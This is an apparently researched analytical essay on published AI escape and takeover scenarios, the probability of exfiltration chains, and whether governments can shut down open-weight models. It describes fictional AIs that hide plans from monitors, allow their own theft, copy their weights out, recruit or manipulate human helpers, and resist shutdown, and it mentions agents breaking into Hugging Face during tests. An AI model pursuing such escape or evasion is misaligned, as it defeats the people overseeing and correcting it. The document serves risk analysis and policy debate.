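Some people think that AI should eventually take humanity's place. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for this and not resist it. His argument is about the long-term future and doesn't imply that anyone should help a present-day model escape. Many who agree with him would presumably want AI to take over lawfully and gradually. Still, most potential accomplices would hesitate if they thought that an escaped AI might displace humanity, while someone who shares Sutton's view might see that as a reason to help. No public case shows anyone acting on this motive, and the number of people at AI companies who hold such views is unknown.

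Someone seeking power would want the AI under their own control. The senior managers in Shlegeris's scenario, who start an unmonitored copy during a power struggle, are an example. They are accomplices if the AI has its own reasons for wanting the copy and encourages them. Otherwise they are misusing their company's model. Limiting access works less well against managers than against other staff, because managers may be among the few who keep access or may decide who does. A two-person rule also offers little protection when one person can fire the other. Managers are also the accomplices most likely to have a large server available. There is no publicly known example of this either, so the concern rests on incentives and written scenarios.

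## Published scenarios that turn on helpers or theft

No AI escape has been confirmed, so people who worry about one have written scenarios, detailed stories of how an AI might get out and what would follow, some offered as forecasts. A scenario's author has to decide who helps the AI, what those people think they are doing, and when somebody could still have stopped it. Readers can then judge whether each step is believable, though a scenario is not evidence that its events will happen.

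### Human allies and a headquarters

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, is more an outline than a story. Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AIs would turn on people. He supposes that they do, that they are about as capable as skilled humans, and that they coordinate, and he asks whether they could win. He thinks they could, mainly through numbers. On his assumptions, training such an AI takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the computing power used for training could instead run a copy for

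10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. Put differently, it could run several hundred million copies for about a year.

Most of those copies would sit in a few large data centres, which people could attack or switch off. The AIs would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers. They might recruit human helpers through deception, threats, or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The helpers would rent servers and acquire property, which the authorities would find hard to detect because all of it would officially belong to humans. Even if people had kept the number of AIs small, one AI could start the same way, with a few hacked servers and a few allies. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people renting computers to trade on financial markets.

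In Karnofsky's scenario, the best time to stop the AIs is before they have a headquarters. After that, they might have enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate while the full extent of the threat was still unclear. He calls the details speculative and offers them only as examples. He argues that nobody should count on any particular way of stopping such a population of AIs, including shutting down servers.

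### A theft, and an AI that allows one

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is probably the best-known of these scenarios. Its five authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-5.

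AI 2027 describes a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, that has had Chinese spies inside it for years. By mid-2026, the company protects its weights to RAND's Security Level 3, apparently a little better than Anthropic's real protections that summer. China's intelligence services think they can steal the weights with the spies' help, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its model Agent-2 might be able to survive and replicate if it escaped, though the tests don't show whether it would try to. China steals Agent-2's weights in February. The scenario leaves open whether the insider whose access the thieves use is friendly, coerced or unwitting.

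Agent-2 plays no part in its own theft. The President has just added security requirements to OpenBrain's government contract, but too late to prevent the theft. An older model that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, but too late to stop it. China's leading AI company, DeepCent, then sets about running the stolen copy, which remains under human control, though not OpenBrain's. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little immediate damage because China already has 40% of its AI computing power in a guarded site cut off from outside networks.

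Agent-4, which appears in September 2027, has goals of its own but never tries to escape. OpenBrain trusts it with more and more work, including the company's cybersecurity and the design of its successor, and an escape attempt would put all that at risk. Officials worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection, and they agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres. The only person who wants to free an AI is made up for a test, in which researchers tell Agent-3 that an AI rights activist has got in and wants to move it to an unmonitored computer.

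The best chance to stop Agent-4 comes in October, when a committee of company and government representatives hears evidence that Agent-4 may be working against them. In the darker of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and Agent-5 wins over officials by giving them excellent advice. According to the AI Futures Project, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. The officials who give Agent-5 more power are accomplices of a sort, though they think they are using it. They don't need to smuggle anything out, because the AI takes over from the servers it already runs on.

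In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Kokotajlo later admitted that this version is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to switch it off. His comment accompanies the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario in which Agent-4 fights back.

This Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may catch it. It could copy out its own weights, but it keeps that as a last resort because it would then have little computing power, no alibi and no powerful allies. Instead, it lets Chinese hackers succeed in their next theft and hides the evidence, without the hackers knowing they had inside help. Since Agent-4 had the duty and the means to stop them, this is assisted exfiltration, not just a theft that an AI failed to prevent.

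DeepCent's staff let their own model, Deep-1, study the stolen copy. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two AIs secretly agree to work together. After the US government concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to terminate it, DeepCent freezes its copies too. By the time the freeze is complete, Agent-4 has sent its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies around the world.

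In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), spies also receive an AI, called U3. According to *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, which compares several such stories, U3 gets past its developer's oversight, gives itself to the spies and also escapes onto the internet from an insecure cloud server. Nobody detects the escape, so nobody responds, and the escaped copies work with the U3 still inside the company. Scientists run experiments for U3, believing they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Criminal groups and cults, which U3 chose because they were easy to manipulate, help it build an industrial base. In the story, U3 defeats the last human resistance by the end of 2026, a timeline that is plainly wrong.

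### Bargaining with governments

Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, described a more open approach in Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. An escaped AI could offer its services to countries that are behind in the AI race or at odds with the leading powers, such as North Korea, Russia or China. The government would provide infrastructure and workers to build server farms or robots under the AI's control. In return, the AI would provide technology that helped the country catch up, starting with benefits the government could check immediately. The AI could point out that if this government refused, another might accept. It could also threaten a country or its leader personally.

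Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The Spaniards were few, and most of the people who overthrew the empire were locals who disliked their rulers. The Spaniards gradually subjugated these allies too.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. His doubt applies to all stories of this kind, since a state that got hold of a powerful AI would surely rather own it than free it. Shulman answered that the AI could say it was not hostile to humanity and that treating its partners well later would take few of its resources. Both claims might even be true. Leaders who distrusted each other enough to race with dangerous AI might also distrust each other enough to take the deal. This explains why a desperate leader might negotiate, but it is a less convincing explanation of why that leader would give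 the AI computers that nobody else could switch off, unless the leader did so mainly because of the threats.

In the follow-up to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids this problem by offering countries control over it instead of asking for freedom. In November 2027, it posts its weights on every public platform it can reach and then contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It promises that any country that runs it will be able to see what it is doing and shut it down at any time.

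The United States threatens sanctions against any government that hosts Agent-4. It also offers to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let inspectors search their large data centres. Its closest allies all accept. More than a dozen other countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse inspection and start using Agent-4, cautiously at first and for low-stakes tasks. As international tension rises, many of them let it control weapons. These governments lose control without intending to free an AI, because each thinks it owns its copy and misjudges what that copy can do. China's leaders behave as the objection predicts and freeze Agent-4 when they begin to doubt it, but by then the weights have left.

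Even with all this help, the AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%. They settle for a deal with the leading American model that gives them three quarters of the universe beyond Earth. Kokotajlo found these events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but took them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises.

### An escape that begins with a download

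Another variant, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, starts with an AI that has no need to escape. In mid-2026, a developer publishes the weights of a model that can keep itself running on rented computers. Some people deploy it carelessly. Others deliberately send copies out with some cryptocurrency and instructions to earn money and replicate. By November 2026, there are about 100,000 copies:

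| What the copies are doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Earning money, mostly for the people who deployed them | 70% |
| Cyberwarfare, with resources from states | 20% |
| Miscellaneous goals, from helping people to spreading a message | 7% |
| Causing destruction | 3% |

Many of these AIs still follow somebody's instructions, but the scenario counts them as rogue because nobody can control what they do. Governments target the most harmful ones first. Eliminating them all would require shutting down most data centres, which governments consider economically unfeasible. The last easy chance to prevent this was before the developer published the weights. In reality, no such population of AIs was publicly known by early December 2026.

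A stronger model, Agent-2, gets out the following year because of greed. The US government is using it for cyberwarfare, and some copies rent computers from commercial cloud companies. One of these companies notices the unusual workload and guesses what it is. If it told the authorities, they would probably confiscate the weights and pay nothing, so either the company or one of its employees extracts them and sells access. Other people persuade copies of Agent-2 to hand over their weights, whereas the usual fear is that an AI will persuade people to help it escape.

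Many countries then make it a crime to pay or assist a rogue AI, and require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. The AIs get around these checks by hacking or by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening people. A few million human activists and several hundred thousand of the AIs join a movement for AI rights. One commenter thought the scenario still underestimated how many people such AIs would win over. The author replied that Agent-2 needs so much hardware that there could never be more than a few million copies, though some might well focus on building a human following.

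### The people an AI could do without

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tell the story of Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable, an AI created by the company Galvanic, has a long-term memory and works as one unified mind. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible path. They could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and skipped from the opening of Chapter 7 to Chapter 9. In their view, then, the gradual expansion makes the story easier to follow, but the danger doesn't depend on it.

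Another page on the site, *Can we just pull the plug?*, argues that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it was too late to respond. By the time its operators noticed, it might have asked a rogue state for refuge in its data centre, or be running smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. Only the first requires anyone's consent. Better preparation might help a little. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests that a great effort to secure the internet would make it harder for an AI to hide there.

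The scenarios differ a good deal in how much they depend on people.

| Scenario | People involved | What they know | Could the AI do without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's headquarters | Allies who rent servers and acquire property | Some know, others are deceived | Probably. It could pose as a customer or hide on a company's own servers |
| Shulman's bargain | Governments that are behind in the AI race | That they are dealing with an AI | Yes. It could also stay hidden while people built what it needed |
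| *AI 2027*, the theft | Spies and an insider | The spies know; the insider may not | No. Agent-2 was not trying to leave |
| The follow-up, leaving OpenBrain | Chinese hackers | That they are stealing a model, but not that it is helping | Yes, but it would have no computing power, alibi or ally |
| The follow-up, after the public leak | Governments that host it | That it is an AI, which they think they can switch off | Mostly not. They have the computers and weapons |
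| Clymer's story | Spies, scientists, criminal groups and cults | The scientists think they are curing a disease | Yes for leaving, probably not for physical work |
| Yudkowsky and Soares on escape | A rogue state, in one of several routes | Not specified | Yes |
| Rogue Replication Timeline | A developer, users and a cloud company or its employee | That it is an AI, but not what will follow | Not at the start |

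In most of these stories, an AI trying to escape could copy its weights without help. It needs people afterward to provide a safe place to run, legally own the servers, and do physical work. Perfectly loyal staff at the developer would therefore prevent only some of these escapes. Defenders also have a chance to stop the AI early on, while it depends on large computers. Shulman thinks the AI is most vulnerable in the earliest phases, because big server farms and their chips are relatively easy to identify.

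A story needs fewer human helpers if its AI is more capable. *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, another story covered in *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, hardly needs them. Its AI, Clippy, pays for computing power with a cryptocurrency scheme, takes over a billion devices and eliminates humanity within a month of arriving. Readers who find the accomplices in other stories implausible may find an AI this capable no easier to believe.

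### One scenario as a chain of conditions

The follow-up to *AI 2027* describes an escape in enough detail to break it into steps. If an AI like Agent-4 exists and wants to escape, at least four things must happen for it to end up running on a government's computers by the published route. The percentages here are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and nobody has measured the real ones.

1. A theft by China succeeds, with Agent-4 hiding it from OpenBrain (50%).
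2. Deep-1 cooperates with Agent-4 and does not expose it (30%).
3. Agent-4 gets its weights out of DeepCent before the freeze is complete (50%).
4. After Agent-4 publishes its weights, at least one government with enough computing power runs it (80%).

If the steps are independent, the chance of all four is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.06

or 6%. None of the steps looks especially unlikely, but together they probably won't happen.

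Independence is a poor assumption, though, because the same skill would help the AI at every step. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, the AI far outclasses the people and systems guarding it, and in the other they are a match for it. The average for each step is the same as before:

| Step | Average | AI outclasses its guards | Guards match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden theft | 50% | 90% | 10% |
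| 2. Deep-1 cooperates | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| 3. Weights leave DeepCent | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 4. A government runs it | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| All four steps | 6% if independent | 40.5% | 0.06% |

The overall chance is the average of 40.5% and 0.06%, or about 20%. This is more than three times the first estimate, although no single step has become more likely on average. The first calculation was wrong because it treated the steps as independent. The correct figure for the third step is its probability given that the first two have happened, and an AI that has got that far is probably very capable.

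Repeated attempts also matter. In the follow-up, Chinese attempts to steal weights are common, so Agent-4 can wait for another if one fails. If the whole chain could start afresh each time, and the AI stayed in the same world throughout, the chance of at least one success would be:

| | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 6% | 46% | 95% |
| Two possible worlds | 20% | 50% | 51% |

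If the steps are independent, an AI that keeps trying will eventually succeed. In the two-world version, further attempts soon stop helping, because an AI whose guards are a match for it will almost always fail again. The result then depends almost entirely on which world we are in, so finding that out would be more useful than refining the estimate for any one step.

Failure can also end the series. China's intelligence services in *AI 2027* expect to get perhaps one chance, because OpenBrain will improve its security after a theft. Suppose each attempt has a 6% chance of success and half of all failures alert the developer, which then stops any further attempts. The chance of ever succeeding is

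0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5) ≈ 11%

however long the AI keeps trying. Spotting half of the failed attempts is a modest standard, and it cuts the chance from near certainty to about one in nine. This works only if the developer acts on the warning. Early signs of trouble at OpenAI did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Hidden assumptions about skill

Some critics think that these stories work only because their AIs are so capable. The AI Futures Project anticipated this objection about persuasion and deliberately avoided claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. Agent-5 wins by ordinary lobbying and office politics, and the project argues that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Shulman likewise said that people resist persuasion quite well and that propaganda is no "magic weapon".

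This is a fair defence of the politics in *AI 2027*, where officials already want to believe that Agent-5 is safe, but it doesn't cover everything else the AIs do. Agent-4 also has to outwit the models and researchers monitoring it, and design a successor that shares its goals, which human researchers have not managed to do reliably. The follow-up assumes even greater abilities. It openly gives persuasion and manipulation a larger role, and its Agent-4 can stop anyone from changing its goals, so it doesn't mind who downloads it. Otherwise, a government might retrain its copy to obey. METR's tests inside Anthropic showed that real models were well short of Agent-4 in early 2026.

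Shulman stressed how hard a takeover would be for the AI. It would have to perform well whenever humans could check its work, even when they asked it for plans to suppress a robot rebellion. No human conspiracy has had to work under those conditions. He put the chance of a forcible takeover at roughly one in four or one in five, and said his estimate varied from day to day.

### How much a detailed story proves

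The usual criticism of scenarios built on long chains of events is that each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable, so readers may find it more convincing than they should. The scenario writers mostly accept that detail lowers the probability, but they don't think this counts against their conclusion. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, faster than the team's median expectation. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares likewise present Sable's story as just an example.

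Shulman gives the best reason for writing such stories anyway. He argues that if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be hard to produce rough, coherent outlines of how it could happen, like samples from the possible futures. Each outline may be very unlikely even if the outcome they share is likely. If ten mutually exclusive outlines each had a 2% chance of coming true, there would be a 20% chance that one of them did.

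Patel suggested that even this is too much to ask, since we can be sure a strong chess program will beat us without knowing which moves it will play. Shulman replied that we can still describe how strong players win, by building a better position and later converting it into captures. Similarly, we can discuss hacking or bargaining without knowing exactly which flaw an AI would exploit or what it would offer.

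His argument works better as a test than as proof. If nobody could write a coherent account of an AI takeover, that would be a reason to doubt the danger. But people can write coherent accounts of many things that never happen, so plausible stories don't show that a takeover is likely. The stories also share assumptions, so they are less independent than Shulman's comparison suggests. If AIs rarely developed goals of their own, or developers reliably noticed when they did, most of these plots would fail for the same reason.

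The AI Futures Project has changed the dates in its scenario more than the plot. In July 2025, it pushed back its median forecast for a superhuman coder, an early milestone in the story, by a year and a half. In a note added that November, the team explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level general AI, while its members' medians were somewhat later. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, considers the timing a minor criticism and asks whether adding 20 years would make readers feel much better. In its view, the harder question is what such AIs would do.

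A contributor to MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) expects events to be slightly slower but more chaotic than in *AI 2027*, with worse information security, more rogue agents, and more confusion and anger over whether AIs are persons. That would mean more chances for theft and probably more people willing to help an AI out of concern for it, a motive that hardly appears in *AI 2027*.

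## Whether an open-weight model can still be switched off

In the follow-up to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 posts its weights online, and no government can take them back. Moonshot and Mistral have deliberately released weights for their own models, which can't be taken back either. If one of these models proved dangerous, a government would need both the ability and the will to stop it. Ability is the simpler matter, because it depends mostly on files, machines and legal powers.

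### The recall argument

The argument that publishing a model's weights makes a full shutdown impossible has four steps:

1. After a developer publishes the weights, many people copy them.
2. Nobody can make all of those people delete their copies.
3. Anyone who still has a copy can run the model.
4. A full shutdown means stopping every running copy, so nobody can bring one about.

Popular models spread quickly. According to Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence in June 2026 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware. Hyperstack was running the K3 model a day after Moonshot published it. A developer that withdrew an obscure model within an hour might do so before anyone had copied it, but it could never be sure that nobody had.

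The copies also cannot be recalled. Removing a model from Hugging Face makes the file harder to find, but anyone with a surviving copy can share it again. Altered versions make a shutdown harder still. The day after Z.ai's release, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. An order to stop Qwen would have to specify whether it covered Rio's version, which presumably has many of the same abilities.

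The argument's weakest point is its assumption that anyone with a copy of the model can run it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, limits this to people "with access to the needed computing power". A personal computer can run a small model, but most people who have K3's file can only store it. Authorities can act against the machines that run K3 even when they can do nothing about copies of the file.

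The conclusion is therefore true of a developer acting alone, but perhaps not of governments acting together, which might remove much of the danger even without stopping every copy.

### What an order would leave running

Suppose that *N* copies of an open-weight model are running, and that a share *s* of them run on hosts that would obey an order to stop. After the order,

copies still running = (1 − *s*) × *N*

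This table uses made-up numbers of copies, but the hardware is roughly what an 8-billion-parameter model and K3 need.

| | Small model | Very large model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for one copy | A personal computer | A server with eight GPUs |
| Running copies (*N*) | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Share on hosts that comply (*s*) | 40% | 95% |
| Copies left | 60,000 | 100 |
| Hardware behind those copies | 60,000 personal computers | 800 data-centre GPUs |

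The order achieves little against the small model. Authorities would have to find tens of thousands of owners who run it on ordinary computers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The order leaves 100 servers still running the large model, and together they would draw about 1.45 megawatts. If their operators rented them for $64 an hour each, the price of Hyperstack's setup, they would pay about $154,000 a day. Sellers, landlords and power companies have records of equipment like this, which investigators could use to begin their search.

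The formula treats *s* as fixed, but some users would move to another host when theirs stopped. If 5% of the 1,900 copies that the order stopped started again on hosts that ignore it, the number still running would nearly double, from 100 to 195. Users could move a small model to a computer they already had, but for a very large one they would have to find spare servers, and many owners of such servers would also be under orders.

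A more serious problem is that the people a shutdown order is meant to stop are the least likely to use a host that obeys it. Suppose the order is a response to 20 of the 2,000 large copies, perhaps because a criminal group runs them. If only five of those 20 are on hosts that comply, the order leaves the other 15 running.

| | All copies | Copies that prompted the order |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 2,000 | 20 |
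| After the order | 100 | 15 |
| Share stopped | 95% | 25% |

The order stops 1,895 harmless copies and only five dangerous ones. It may still be worth giving, because it narrows investigators' search. Of the 100 remaining copies, 15 are dangerous, compared with one in a hundred before. But the share of use that goes through hosts that obey is a poor guide to how much danger an order would remove.

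How much the remaining copies matter also depends on the kind of harm. A mass cyberattack may need thousands of copies, so cutting the number to 100 could prevent it, but other harms need only one copy. If each copy independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, cutting 2,000 copies to 100 would lower the overall chance from 86% to under 10%. If each had a 5% chance, the same cut would lower the overall chance only from near certainty to 99%.

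Finally, a shutdown order has to keep working for as long as anyone has the model's file. Computing power tends to get cheaper, so the cost that makes very large models hard to run, and therefore easier to stop, will fall. If the price halved every two years, for example, a copy of K3 that costs $64 an hour now would cost $8 an hour in six years, and far more people could afford to run it without a host. A very large open-weight model is therefore easiest to stop soon after its release.

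### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, no law specifically requires a developer to be able to shut its models down. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to change this. It would require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things.

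The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies only when a company and its system meet several conditions.

| Condition | What the text requires | What this leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Computing power for development worth over $100 million at US cloud prices | Cheaper models, however capable |
| Operation | The company runs the system, or a larger system that includes it | Developers that only publish weights |
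| Access | The company offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar | Models that a company keeps for itself |
| Revenue | At least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | New models and less profitable ones |
| Purpose | Some commercial use | Personal, academic and other non-commercial use |

The size condition alone could exclude some very large open-weight models. Mistral's two-month training run for Large 4 took about 5.8 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate that Hyperstack's figures imply for an H100, the run would cost about $12 million. Even at five times that rate, it would cost well under $100 million, unless regulators also counted earlier experiments.

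In a CNBC interview that August, Lieu said that his bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though he did not rule out adding them to an "alert system" later. His office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes him calling them "a difficult problem", because people who download a model can change whatever they want and the developer can't fix it afterwards. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, considers it obvious that such models cannot have a kill switch and counts three ways they fall outside the bill.

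The bill's text is slightly broader than Lieu's description, because its definition of a covered entity doesn't require the company to have trained the model. If K3 cost enough to develop, a cloud company that earned $500 million in a year from hosting it would be covered. The company would have to be able to stop the copies on its own servers, but it couldn't stop copies elsewhere. If ten companies each earned $100 million a year from hosting K3, the bill would cover none of them, even though their combined revenue from it would be $1 billion.

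The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, could change these definitions. It would have to review them within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards, and to consider, among other factors, how a developer makes its weights available. The agency could therefore bring open-weight developers under the law, but wouldn't have to. However, a rule requiring them to be able to stop every copy would in practice forbid them to publish the weights. As thezvi notes, supporters of open models have reason to fear such a change, but he replies that the government already has other ways to impose a ban if it wants one.

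His other objections apply to closed models too. Because the revenue condition is based on the previous calendar year, every new product starts out uncovered, and he thinks a model's first day is its most dangerous. If the bill had been law when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the model's own revenue could not have brought it under the rules before January 2027. By then, Anthropic or its rivals might have more capable models.

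The bill also excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Otherwise, it covers four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that nobody intended and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

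The last of these would cover an early step in self-exfiltration. But the exclusion for tests may leave out the incidents that made the bill urgent. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into other companies during tests.

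A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left their controlled environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. That reading seems reasonable, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown order would surely argue that its hacking exercise qualified. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system affects anyone outside the test.

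A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the department then checks. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. Of the four acts that people call "shutting down", the bill covers three and rules out deletion, at least while the order applies. This is probably the right choice, because investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong. But a dangerous model would still exist as a file that someone could steal or restart, so the company would have to guard it.

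The penalties may be too small to deter the largest companies. A company that defied an order would pay up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. If it earned more than that from the model, it would lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying the order. thezvi calls the fine "highly affordable" and thinks court orders, which the government could also seek, would matter more.

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, also contains an emergency shutdown power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are already building their own emergency shutdown mechanisms, but researchers don't yet know whether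 these would stop a system designed to evade them.

### Withdrawal under European law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no revenue threshold of this kind. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that fails to comply. National authorities can also require companies that supply or use an AI system, including some hosts, to withdraw it if it presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules.

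Withdrawal would work on an open-weight model up to a point. The provider could stop offering the file, and companies in the EU could stop selling access to it. Recall is harder. In product law, it usually means that a supplier gets goods back from customers or has them put out of use, as a carmaker does with faulty brakes. Moonshot could ask everyone who downloaded K3 to delete it, but it doesn't know who they all are. The Commission can fine a developer for not taking steps it could have taken, but a fine won't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The Commission also has no authority over a server in Singapore or Texas that serves no one in Europe.

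### Publication, hosting and hardware

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that a product has to pass through and that only a few parties control. At least three stages in the life of an open-weight model might be chokepoints: publication, hosting and the supply of hardware.

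Restricting publication would give the most complete control, because the developer has the only copies until then. US export rules have so far not restricted it. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 limited exports of certain closed models' weights but exempted any model whose weights were public, as described in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the US Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way.

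American rules would do little about the many leading open-weight models that come from China. The Chinese government could stop its own companies from publishing, but Webster finds that it has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping listed both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability" as priorities. Webster thinks the observers who took the speech as a commitment to open release overlooked the second priority.

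Governments can act fastest at the hosting stage. The US order of June 2026 against two Claude models took effect within hours because Anthropic could disable them for every customer. With an open-weight model, a government would have to address many companies. A company that sells access to K3 by name knows that it runs K3 and can stop. A company that only rents out servers may not know what its customers run on them, and could obey an order to stop a model only after inspecting customers' work or asking them about it. The share *s* in the made-up case would therefore depend partly on how much cloud companies know about what their customers run.

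A shutdown order also applies only in the country that issues it. If American hosts drop a model and Chinese hosts keep it, users can still reach it over the internet unless their own government blocks the service. Stopping most copies of a leading open-weight model would probably require at least the United States and China to act together, because much of the world's AI hardware and many of its AI companies are in those two countries.

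Hardware is scarcer than weights or hosting, and much harder to copy. Companies in the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, and the US and a few allies have much of the world's computing capacity. This gives their governments influence over who can run the largest models. They could learn more about where the machines are by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories of advanced chips or requiring chips that can confirm their location.

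But control over new chips works slowly, because it limits how many servers a country can add next year and doesn't affect the ones already there. It could keep a population of unwanted copies from growing but could not end one in a crisis. It also does nothing about models small enough to run on a personal computer. Controls work on things that are scarce and hard to copy, unlike published weights. Just Security argues that, in competition between countries, export controls still impose costs where a few suppliers dominate, as in chipmaking equipment, but are unlikely to succeed when innovation spreads through open-weight releases.

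### Copies that nobody controls

Every copy discussed so far has had an operator who could be ordered to shut it down. When a model spreads by itself to other people's computers, as Qwen3.6-27B did in Palisade's experiment, the owners may not know it is there. Unlike someone who downloaded it on purpose, they would presumably want it gone. The authorities would then have to find the copies, and most owners would be glad to help.

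At RAND, Michael Vermeer examined what a government could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone:

- a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which disables electronics over a wide area and usually means a nuclear explosion far above the ground
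- a shutdown of the global internet
- specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue AI

None of these measures is much like switching a model off. An electromagnetic pulse would damage hospitals and power grids along with the servers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reports Vermeer's view that a complete shutdown of the global network would be particularly difficult. A shutdown would also leave copies running, because a model on its own server doesn't need an internet connection to run, though without one it could do far less harm to others.

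The AI tools remain hypothetical. One kind would hunt down and destroy rogue copies, and another would spread quickly and use up the computing resources they need. Vermeer was unsure whether the second kind could compete. Gruetzemacher thinks the first would probably need to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting, so a government would have to release one AI with very few limits to stop another. He adds that neither tool cuts an AI off from what it depends on as directly as closing a data centre does.

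RAND also ran an exercise four times in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. Such exercises can prepare officials to choose between options, but Vermeer's study suggests that officials may have no good options.

Gruetzemacher tries to fill in the less extreme options. He starts from the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Plans for a response make sense only in the costly cases. In the impossible ones, the useful work comes earlier, in designing infrastructure so that they don't arise. He divides responses to a hostile AI into three classes:

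| Class | What authorities would restrict | Wider harm from doing so |
|---|---|---|
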